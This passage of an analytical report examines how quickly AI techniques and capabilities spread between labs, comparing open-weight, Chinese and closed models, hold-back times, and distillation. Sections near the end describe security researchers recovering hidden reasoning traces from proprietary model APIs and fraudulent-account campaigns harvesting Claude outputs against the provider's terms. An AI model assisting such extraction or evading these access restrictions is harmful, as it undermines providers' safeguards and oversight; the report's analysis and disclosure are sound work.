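in effective compute. At 3 months the factor is 7.5^0.154, or about 1.4. At 12 months it is 7.5^0.615, or about 3.5. A lab that would otherwise have scored 70% on MMLU-Pro would score about 68% with the 3-month delay and about 60% with the 12-month one.

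The same rate can be used to convert the gain from a private technique into months of shared progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom Josephson quotes, has written that every frontier company regularly finds many improvements, often equivalent to about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. At 3.5-fold progress a year, these gains equal about 2, 7 and 22 months of shared progress. A lab that kept one tenfold improvement to itself could therefore be nearly two years behind its rivals on everything else and still match them overall.

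An annual rate of 3.5 agrees with several other estimates. Amodei guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes, and a study of open models found about threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives figures between fourfold and eightfold, depending on which generation of Meta's Llama models serves as the reference and how its researchers define the frontier. The confidence intervals run from no progress at all to tenfold. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, because it tries to include improvements in post-training. The cost of a delay depends heavily on which rate is right:

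| Months behind | 2-fold a year | 3.5-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 50-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 10 | 50 |

Mertens and colleagues' own coefficients suggest that progress was less smooth than these figures assume. The period effect is 0.702 for the middle period and 0.692 for the last, so all of the measured gain came by about February 2024. On those numbers, a 3-month lag corresponded to a factor of about 1.8 in 2023 and made no difference in 2024. The true path was probably less extreme, because the periods are long and the standard errors are large, but a single monthly rate hides how the pace changed.

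The calculation also assumes that the 7.5-fold figure applies to frontier labs, but small developers made most of the 809 models. Among the 122 models from major developers, the same formula gives a 2.2-fold gain, and the coefficient behind it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among the larger half of those models, it gives a gain of about 50-fold. These estimates vary too much between samples to calculate the effect of a month's delay precisely.

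Other assumptions are that the late lab is equally late on every shared technique, that it has the same data and private methods as its rivals, and that shared progress consists of techniques it could have copied. Better public datasets and more practice on benchmark-style questions would also raise the period effect. The formula also gives a technique the same factor at any scale. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the slope for compute over time, which supports this, but the experiments on transformers and recurrent networks suggest otherwise.

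Finally, the study leaves out reasoning models because its data don't include the compute they use while thinking. Reasoning-model training was probably the most valuable new technique of the period, and rivals had it within about five months of o1-preview. Adding the ten excluded reasoning models to the analysis lowered the estimated contribution of scale to progress at the frontier, although scale remained the largest factor.

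### What it costs to rebuild a known technique

A lab that is behind must test a technique before it can use it. Barnett's catalogue gives an idea of how much compute that takes. For each of the 36 innovations in it, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the original paper's experiments. He also recorded how much hardware the researchers had.

The experiments for the original transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. Those for grouped-query attention took 1.9 × 10²¹. Those for DeepSeek's latent attention, among the most compute-intensive in the catalogue, took 1.6 × 10²³, which is less than 1% of the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Cottier and colleagues cite for GPT-4. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training, because they do the same calculation faster and researchers only had to check the speed. Some of those nine still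 needed a lot of hardware. The experiments for one method of splitting a model across chips used the equivalent of about 480 Nvidia H100 chips.

Barnett studied whether governments could slow AI research by limiting compute. He found that about half of the innovations could have been developed with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and about half within the capacity of eight H100s. The compute needed for experiments is therefore rarely a serious barrier for a lab trying to catch up. But among innovations that needed substantial training, the requirement grew 2.5-fold a year, and if this continued, the median would be about 10²⁴ operations in 2028.

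Barnett's figures count only the experiments in published papers. They leave out failed attempts, so they understate what the inventor spent, but this matters less for a copier, who already knows which attempt worked. The figures also leave out later tests at large scale. This matters more, because a lab still has to check that a technique works in its own system before risking a full training run on it. Meta's caution about mixture-of-experts in Llama 3 is an example. He also excluded closed models and post-training, so the catalogue doesn't cover the methods that frontier labs are now most likely to keep secret.

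### Whether copying can offset a tenfold compute gap

When experiments need little compute, a lab with little compute can more easily copy one that has more. In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether this could make up for having a tenth of the compute. A gap that large is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

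Epoch AI argues that if a technique makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute remains a tenfold gap in effective compute. Copying closes the gap only if the lab with less compute gains more from it, and Epoch AI sees little reason to expect that. Labs with more compute read the same papers and can copy smaller labs just as easily, particularly if the smaller labs release their weights. Researchers move between labs in both directions. The leader also keeps improving while a copier trains its new model.

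Epoch AI adds two pieces of evidence that labs must still do much of the research themselves, even with copying. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could simply copy rivals' discoveries. An economics study found that when other firms in related technologies raise their research spending by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3%. Epoch AI acknowledges that this isn't directly comparable, and market value is a remote proxy for model quality. Its writer thinks training on a rival's outputs probably narrows the compute gap severalfold, but doubts that it closes the gap completely.

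Reasoning models are a difficult case. R1 slightly beat o1's published score on the AIME, although that is a single maths exam. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that R1 used about a tenth of o1's compute. Epoch AI accepts that a breakthrough of this size could offset a tenfold gap in compute, but points out that OpenAI, which is rich in compute, made the breakthrough.

A brief from MIT IDE (2026), a research initiative on the digital economy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a different reason for doubt. It compares a model trained on a constant budget of $1,000 with models whose budgets keep growing. The expensive models pull ahead at first, but the gap in prediction error later narrows, because each extra dollar buys a smaller improvement while cheaper chips and better algorithms also help the $1,000 model. However, a narrower gap in prediction error needn't mean a narrower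 gap in ability. In Mertens and colleagues' regression, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds whatever the model's starting score. That raises a score of 30% by 19 percentage points but a score of 85% by only 8, so two models' test scores can converge simply because both are near the maximum.

The most serious challenge comes from measurements of catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, separates this from progress at the frontier. One of its calculations gives a 16-fold fall each year. Its author expects about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. At 20-fold, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute could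 match the leader's current model in about 9 months. It would need about 7 months at 60-fold, and 25 months at the threefold rate usually quoted for algorithmic progress.

Mertens and colleagues' results are compatible with these high rates. The compute that major developers needed to score 15% fell 50-fold in at most 26 months, or at least sixfold a year. With small developers included, it fell 8,000-fold, or at least sixtyfold a year. However, 15% is a low score, and a small model may reach it by training on text that resembles the test. Participants in the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* raised the same worry about the higher estimates. One thought they were too high, partly because developers tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, but added that such objections don't affect the part of the analysis based on pretraining. Rohin Shah,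 a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up progress.

Epoch AI's argument is compatible with a high catch-up rate. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute may reach each of the leader's capability levels within a year but never overtake it, because the leader applies the same improvements to more compute. The compute gap then produces a roughly constant delay in capability. The catch-up rate also combines copied techniques with better data, distillation and the lab's own discoveries, so a lab could take 9 months to match a rival's model even if it had learned all of the rival's techniques in the first week.

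## Capability gaps between rival models as a measure of delay

It is easier to measure how long a lab takes to match a rival's model than how long it takes to learn a technique, because anyone can test a released model without knowing how its developer built it. Researchers can therefore measure capability gaps even for closed models whose techniques are secret. But the gaps depend on everything that makes a model good, not just its techniques.

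### Reading a gap in months

The gap in months is the time since the leader first beat the follower's current best score. Most of the figures here use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.60 in Epoch AI's data from that May. The first closed model above that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 with a score of 153.45, so Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind. One day earlier, Moonshot's best model was Kimi K2.5, with 148.22, a score that GPT-5 had beaten at least 255 days before. The release therefore cut Moonshot's gap by more than three months. The gap then grew by a day every day, reaching 191 days by 28 May. To smooth out these jumps, Epoch AI calculates the gap for every day in a period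 and averages the results.

The scores are also uncertain. The interval around Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 151 to 161, so the two models could easily be equally capable. To account for this, Epoch AI randomly resamples the benchmark results many times and recalculates every model's score each time. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older leader if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If Kimi K2.6 counted as level with Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro from December (154.19), the gap would be measured from 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. It would then be 74 days instead of 153.

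A gap of this kind measures how old the leader's capabilities were when the follower reached them, so it does not show how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current ones. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35, three days after Kimi K2.6 came out. A gap measured at Kimi K2.6's release does not show how long an open-weight model will need to match that score.

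### Open-weight and Chinese models

Epoch AI has published two long series of model comparisons. One compares the best open-weight model with the best model of any kind. The other compares the best Chinese model with the best American one, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The two gaps look alike, which Epoch AI found unsurprising because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

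Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models can attack computer systems in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. They were also tested on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model tested was Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, from June 2026. It did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and about as well on the 32-step attack as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.

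The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks. For each one, it sets several score thresholds and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each threshold. The questions are public for nine of the benchmarks and private, or mostly private, for the other eight, which makes those eight harder for developers to train on.

Smaller comparisons use other tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the month-gap method to an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The Decoder reports a comparison by Lyptus Research on offensive cyber tasks. Two more comparisons come from Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*. One of them, from 16 October 2026, is the newest figure in the table.

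| Test | Source | Period or model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, open-weight models | Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 on average |
| ECI, open-weight models | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| ECI, Chinese models | Epoch AI | From 2023 | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
| Cyber tasks | AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 |
| Cyber tasks | AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | 4–7 |
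| Offensive cyber tasks | The Decoder | 2026 | 5.7 |
| Artificial Analysis index | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 |
| Nine public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 4–6 |
| Eight private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 8–10 |
| Furniture assembly from photos | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 |
| ECI for cyber tasks | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 |

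The measured gap for a single model depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on a general index, 4 on short cyber tasks and nearly 7 on long ones. AISI's upper figure of 7 months is also slightly too low, because DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on the 32-step attack. It did worse on that test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a frontier model for cyber tasks even when it came out.

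### Whether these gaps have widened

Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four, but the measurement error is larger than that change. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher, instead of accepting a statistical tie, the 2026 figure rose from four months to six. The gap in points was about 7 in the first period and 8 in the second, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, 8 points is about 7 months of progress and the interval is 6 to 9 months, a range three times as large as the reported change. The second period is also only five months long, so a single strong release can change its average a lot.

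The gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed since the start of the series. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. By the same measure, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on the May 2026 scores. That drop is too large to be noise in the scores, but most of it reflects Chinese labs getting started. The gap shows no clear trend within the later period. According to Epoch AI, Tang Jie, Zhipu AI's founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap may really be widening.

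AISI found that the gap on cyber tasks had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7, but these ranges overlap, and the second is based on two models. The narrowing also may not last. AISI's researchers saw some of their largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that their result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's estimate of 6–7 months for the newer GLM-5.3 could be an early sign that the gap is growing again, but it comes from different tests.

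*How far behind are open models?* provides the best evidence that the gap is widening. It finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since then on both public and private benchmarks. The two sets of benchmarks don't overlap, which makes a coincidence less likely. However, the paper has only about 110 data points, and some of the older scores come from the developers themselves. Claude Opus 4.7 also made most of the decisions about which data points were reliable when a benchmark hadn't covered every important model.

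Benchmarks may also have overstated R1's capability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. If they are right, open models were further behind in January 2025 than the benchmarks indicated, and the gap has widened less since then than it appears to have.

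### Gaps among the leading closed labs

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are closer in capability to each other than to any open-weight developer. The next table lists models that set a record on the ECI and how long another lab took to beat each one. Most of the dates and scores come from Epoch AI's May 2026 data, but o1's come from its data on record-setting models and GPT-4's from its comparison of China and the United States. The table leaves out some records that the same lab soon broke, such as GPT-5.4 Pro's.

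| Record-setting model | Date | ECI | First model from another lab to beat it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 125.8 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024, or an earlier model | At most 464 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 147.3 | Grok 4 | 84 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | 153.5 | GPT-5.2 | 23 |
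| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 154.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | 155.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 2026 | 156.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | 159.4 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |

The last row uses two other sources. ProPakistani reports that Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by one ECI point, and Artificial Analysis (2026) covered its release on 9 June.

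The leader's advantage over the next closed lab has shrunk from about three months in 2025 to between two weeks and two months since November. The scores are too close to say who was ahead on a given day. For example, Grok 4 beat o3 by 0.16 points, but both scores have intervals about ten points wide. The release dates are exact, though, and several labs have clearly been trading places near the top. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

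Part of this change comes from faster release schedules. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 in less than five months. When each new model is a small step, each record is easier to beat, so the time between records shrinks even if the labs' relative positions stay the same.

Measuring the time until the fifth of the nine labs reaches a model's level gives a steadier result. On the May 2026 scores, Google, Anthropic and xAI had all passed o1 by early July 2025, and Alibaba became the fifth lab at that level later that month, seven months after o1's release. Google passed GPT-5 in November 2025, Anthropic in February 2026, Meta in early April, and Moonshot and Alibaba on 20 April, about eight months after GPT-5's release. A one-month difference between two cases is not evidence of a trend. The field as a whole seems to be about as far behind as before, although the top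 two or three labs have become harder to separate.

### Why a capability gap is not a technique gap

A follower with fewer chips will usually score lower than the leader even if it knows all the same techniques, so followers look further behind in technique than they are. Kimi K2.5 is an example. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and, more speculatively, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out 173 days after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower. Mertens and colleagues' estimates imply that techniques shared across the field improve 3.5-fold a year, or about 1.8-fold in 173 days, which leaves a factor of about six unexplained. If better techniques accounted for all of it, Moonshot would have been well ahead of OpenAI in technique, which is possible but unlikely.

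Distillation is a more likely explanation for part of it. It passes on some of a stronger model's ability without revealing how its developer produced it, so the capability gap understates how far behind the follower is in technique. Buck makes this point about open-weight models, whose developers he thinks probably used a lot of distillation. If distillation cuts the compute a lab needs threefold, in line with Epoch AI's severalfold guess, the saving equals about ten months of progress in technique at 3.5-fold a year. A lab four months behind in capability could then be more than a year behind in technique. How much distillation contributes is disputed. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes Zhipu's progress as "really not a distillation story", even though GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on some benchmarks.

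Training on benchmark-style questions also makes followers look closer than they are. The four-month difference between the public and private results in *How far behind are open models?* gives a rough idea of the effect's size, and Epoch AI also says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. Other errors could exaggerate the gap by raising closed models' scores. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and has access to most of its problems. Commercial services receive the questions on another, ARC-AGI, when their models are tested. *How far behind are open models?* also ran open models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse.

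Poorer data lowers a lab's scores and, like a shortage of chips, makes its techniques look further behind than they are. The LessWrong post suggests that large closed labs have more varied data and learn more from business customers. It also suggests that followers are probably even further behind on real work than on private benchmarks, but much of that extra gap would come from data rather than from techniques the followers don't know.

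The gap between open and closed models also depends on which labs choose to publish their weights. Meta released its open-weight Llama models for years, but Muse Spark, from April 2026, is available only through Meta's own service. Muse Spark scores 155.11, well above Kimi K2.6. If Meta had published the weights at release, the open-weight gap would have fallen to about two months, even though no lab had learned anything new. Labs can also delay publication. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

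These effects can hide changes in how fast techniques spread. Epoch AI's writer guesses, with low confidence, that the compute gap between Chinese and American labs has stayed about the same, and that this is why the capability gap has too. He expects export controls and American spending on data centres to keep the compute gap from narrowing much over the next two or three years, and thinks it may well widen. If it does, followers will fall further behind in capability even if they learn every technique as quickly as they do now.

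### Models that labs hold back

All of these gaps use release dates, but a lab has a capability before it releases it. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before its release, according to Buck, and kept o1's technique private for at least ten months. The adjustment to a measured gap is simple if the holding times are known:

gap between the labs' internal dates = gap between release dates + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

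Suppose that followers always release a model one month after finishing it, while leaders take seven months in one period and two in the next. If the measured gap rose from 3 months to 4, the internal gap would have fallen from 9 months to 5. Real holding times are much less certain. GPT-4's seven months included post-training and safety testing, which any follower would also need to do, so not all of that time was extra lead.

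Buck thinks the interval has shrunk because competition pushes companies to release models soon after they finish training and testing them. In *How useful is the information you get*, he gives the recent example of Claude Mythos Preview, whose evaluation results Anthropic published about a month after it began using the model internally. He adds that Anthropic didn't plan to release the model, so rivals quickly learned what it could do but couldn't use it.

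The Mythos case shows that a single holding time no longer describes the delay, because outsiders now hear about a capability sooner but, in this case, have had to wait longer to use it freely. The public first got a model from this line, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, about two months after AISI saw a jump in cyber ability in Mythos Preview. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but Artificial Analysis reports that Anthropic added guardrails, including for requests that look like attempts at distillation. According to ProPakistani, Anthropic then suspended access to both models after a US government directive.

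Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, expected more models to stay private. Their example was a model that reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but that OpenAI didn't plan to release for months. As models get better at research, a lab has more to gain by using its best one itself than by selling it to competitors. Buck agrees that the interval before release could grow again if one company gets far enough ahead to feel less pressure to release.

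The two episodes with the longest known holding times, GPT-4 and o1, both fall in the earlier of Epoch AI's two periods for open-weight models. The three-month average for that period therefore probably understates the true gap by more than the four-month average for early 2026 does, and the true gap may have shrunk between the periods even though the average rose slightly. In the second half of 2026, followers could instead be falling further behind without any change in the published gap, if the leading labs are now keeping their strongest models in-house for longer. A model that its developer never releases may never get an ECI score, which Epoch AI names as one of two reasons why its estimate may be too low.

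## What outsiders learn from a rival's model

Besides measuring how good a newly released model is, rivals can look for clues to how its developer built it and train their own models on its answers. Clues help a rival rebuild a technique, while training on answers passes on some of the model's ability but not the technique.

### What shows from outside

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "observability" to mean how easily outsiders can detect or infer a technique from a system's behaviour or other external signals. In their framework, it is one of four properties that affect how hard a technique is to protect. The others are the technique's size and complexity, the number of staff who need to know it, and the form it takes, such as code, documents or someone's memory. They found no strong link between a technique's value and how easy it is to protect. The transformer's attention mechanism,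 for instance, is valuable but compact enough to leak in a conversation at a party.

They think outsiders can partly infer a new model's architecture from its benchmark results, outputs and response times. None of these signs is conclusive:

| Sign | What it may indicate | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How many parameters the model uses per token | Better chips, or fewer users sharing them |
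| Price | How much the model costs to run | Thin margins, subsidies or cheaper hardware |
| Context length | An efficient form of attention | Chips with more memory |
| Output style | Which other models supplied training text | Similar training data from the web |
| Visible reasoning | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Imitation of another model's reasoning |

Speed allows the most direct calculation of a model's size, because chips have to read from memory every parameter that a token uses. Suppose a server reads 24 terabytes a second, each parameter takes one byte, and the model writes 120 tokens a second for each user. The server can then read at most 24,000/120 = 200 GB per token, so the model uses no more than about 200 billion parameters per token. It could be a dense model of that size or a mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its two trillion parameters at a time.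 The limit is higher if the developer spreads the model over several servers or uses software that writes more than one token per pass, and outsiders seldom know whether it does either. Epoch AI used speed to judge that OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, but treated this as weak evidence.

A model's writing style can hint at where its training data came from. Some researchers find the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often, then group models with similar patterns into a kind of family tree. According to Epoch AI, one reading of such a tree is that DeepSeek switched from training on text from OpenAI's models to text from Google's Gemini. The Epoch AI writer wasn't sure how much to conclude from this, and had also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might be trained on DeepSeek's data. Even a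 correct tree would identify only the source of the data, not how the developer used it.

Training methods leave the fewest traces. Nobody could tell from R1's answers whether DeepSeek had used GRPO or PPO, or that it had set the clipping limit unusually high. Reasoning models fall in between, because anyone could see that o1 took longer to answer and scored better, but not how OpenAI had trained it. Mixture-of-experts, efficient attention and reasoning models all became visible to outsiders in the end, so the time they took to spread probably understates how long a technique takes if it stays hidden.

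A product can also reveal techniques used around the model. In 2026 the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, leaked. Claude Code gives the model instructions, files and tools, so its source code can show a rival how Anthropic organises the model's work on a long task. The model runs on remote servers, so the program contains neither the model's weights nor the methods used to train it.

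### Recovering hidden reasoning

Since o1, American labs have mostly kept their models' raw chains of thought from users, partly because rivals could train on them. Early attempts to learn from these models therefore used their answers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, describes a paper from November 2024, two months after o1-preview came out. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

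Later efforts superseded that work by targeting the hidden reasoning itself. In early July 2026, security researchers recovered hidden reasoning in plain text from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. They told the companies before publishing their results in August as *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, and the attacks stopped working after the companies acknowledged the report. OpenAI confirmed the weaknesses. The recovered text is valuable training data, but it doesn't include a model's parameters or the procedure that taught it to reason.

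OpenAI detected about 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and linked a core group to people associated with Moonshot. It said the attempts hadn't necessarily succeeded and that it had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

### What distillation passes on

In distillation, the model that supplies the training material is the teacher and the one that learns from it is the student. Google researchers developed the modern form in 2015 to make smaller versions of their own models. At each point in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token w a probability p(w), and the student gives it a probability q(w). Training changes the student to reduce

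L = −Σ p(w) · ln q(w), summed over all possible tokens w.

Distillation can train a student model to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A rival using a closed model usually sees only the token the teacher picked, w\*, so it trains its student to reduce −ln q(w\*) instead, where q(w\*) is the probability the student gives that token. If the teacher gave "so" a probability of 0.6 and "thus" 0.3, and picked "so", the rival doesn't learn that "thus" was a close alternative. Over many samples, training on the picked tokens pushes the student towards the same probabilities, but it needs more text.

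DeepSeek's smaller versions of R1 show how much a student can gain. DeepSeek trained existing Qwen2.5 models, made by Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples. At roughly 5,000 tokens each, that is about 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compared the results on the AIME and MATH competition problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
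|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen-14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student uses nearly as much computation per token as R1, yet it scores 3 points lower on MATH and more than 9 points lower on GPQA. One possible reason is that R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so it can store more of the facts that science questions require. The smallest student scores little better on GPQA than the 25% it would get by guessing. All the students' scores also reflect abilities the Qwen models had before DeepSeek trained them.

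Epoch AI interprets these results as a severalfold reduction in the pretraining compute needed for a given GPQA score, and a reduction of several orders of magnitude for MATH. It finds the difference suspicious, because a reduction that depends so much on the benchmark is weak evidence about general ability. For broader ability, it relies on other cases. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, although distillation was only part of its training. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini model did considerably worse on some benchmarks. These comparisons measure different things, so Epoch AI offers only a weak guess of a severalfold reduction.

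Epoch AI's writer would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks and worse elsewhere, and OpenAI's mini models are often weaker at recalling facts. Leading labs could also keep their best models to themselves. A model that reasons well across many kinds of tasks typically needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning, so a lab that distills a rival's model still has to build training environments and run the training.

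Distillation taught the Qwen students to reason at length, but they kept their own dense architecture and did not gain R1's mixture of experts or latent attention. The 4 billion tokens also don't describe GRPO or the fixed rules that DeepSeek used for rewards, which other labs know about because DeepSeek published them. A lab that had only R1's answers could have built a good reasoning model without knowing how to train the next one from scratch.

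A lab that depends on distillation has to collect new answers whenever the teacher model improves. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

### The accusations against Chinese labs

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and forbids customers from using it to train competing models. The last column of the table is a rough conversion that assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a figure Epoch AI takes from Nathan Lambert of Interconnects.

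| Lab | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the lab wanted | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, graded answers, replies to politically sensitive questions | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | 130 billion |

DeepSeek's total from Claude is less than half of the 4 billion tokens it used to train the models it distilled from R1, so Claude's answers can have been only a small part of its training data, unless Anthropic missed most of the traffic. MiniMax's total is more than 30 times that 4 billion, and Lambert thought that about 100 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

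When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower can therefore start copying a new model's abilities within a day of its release, long before it could rebuild the techniques behind them.

In an unusual case, Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which made Claude the reward model for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. That would give DeepSeek a missing part of the training process, but it wouldn't show how Anthropic taught Claude to judge answers.

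Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. It hasn't published the underlying records. Anthropic competes with these labs and supports export controls on chips. It argued that the labs' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models.

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it denied that distillation explained its results and told China's National Business Daily that the gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The February accusation concerned earlier models. In a meeting with American officials that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against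 intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment.

By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, about twelve times the February total, and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu AI. Better detection may account for some of the rise. American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation the same month. None of these disclosures measures how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out.

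People who have seen more of the evidence disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and served on OpenAI's board until 2023, took a position closer to the second. In April, she said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies, but that several other factors were at least as important. Distillation can speed up or replace some stages of development, mainly by supplying training data, but it can't copy a whole model. She thought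 it was probably not even the main reason Chinese labs follow so quickly, and she warned against policies that assume their progress rests only on theft.

Toner's view fits the other evidence better. DeepSeek invented latent attention, and Zhipu and Meituan improved on DeepSeek's sparse attention. Distillation can't supply designs like these, but it may explain a good part of the benchmark scores of models like Kimi K2.5, which came closer to GPT-5 than Moonshot's compute would suggest.

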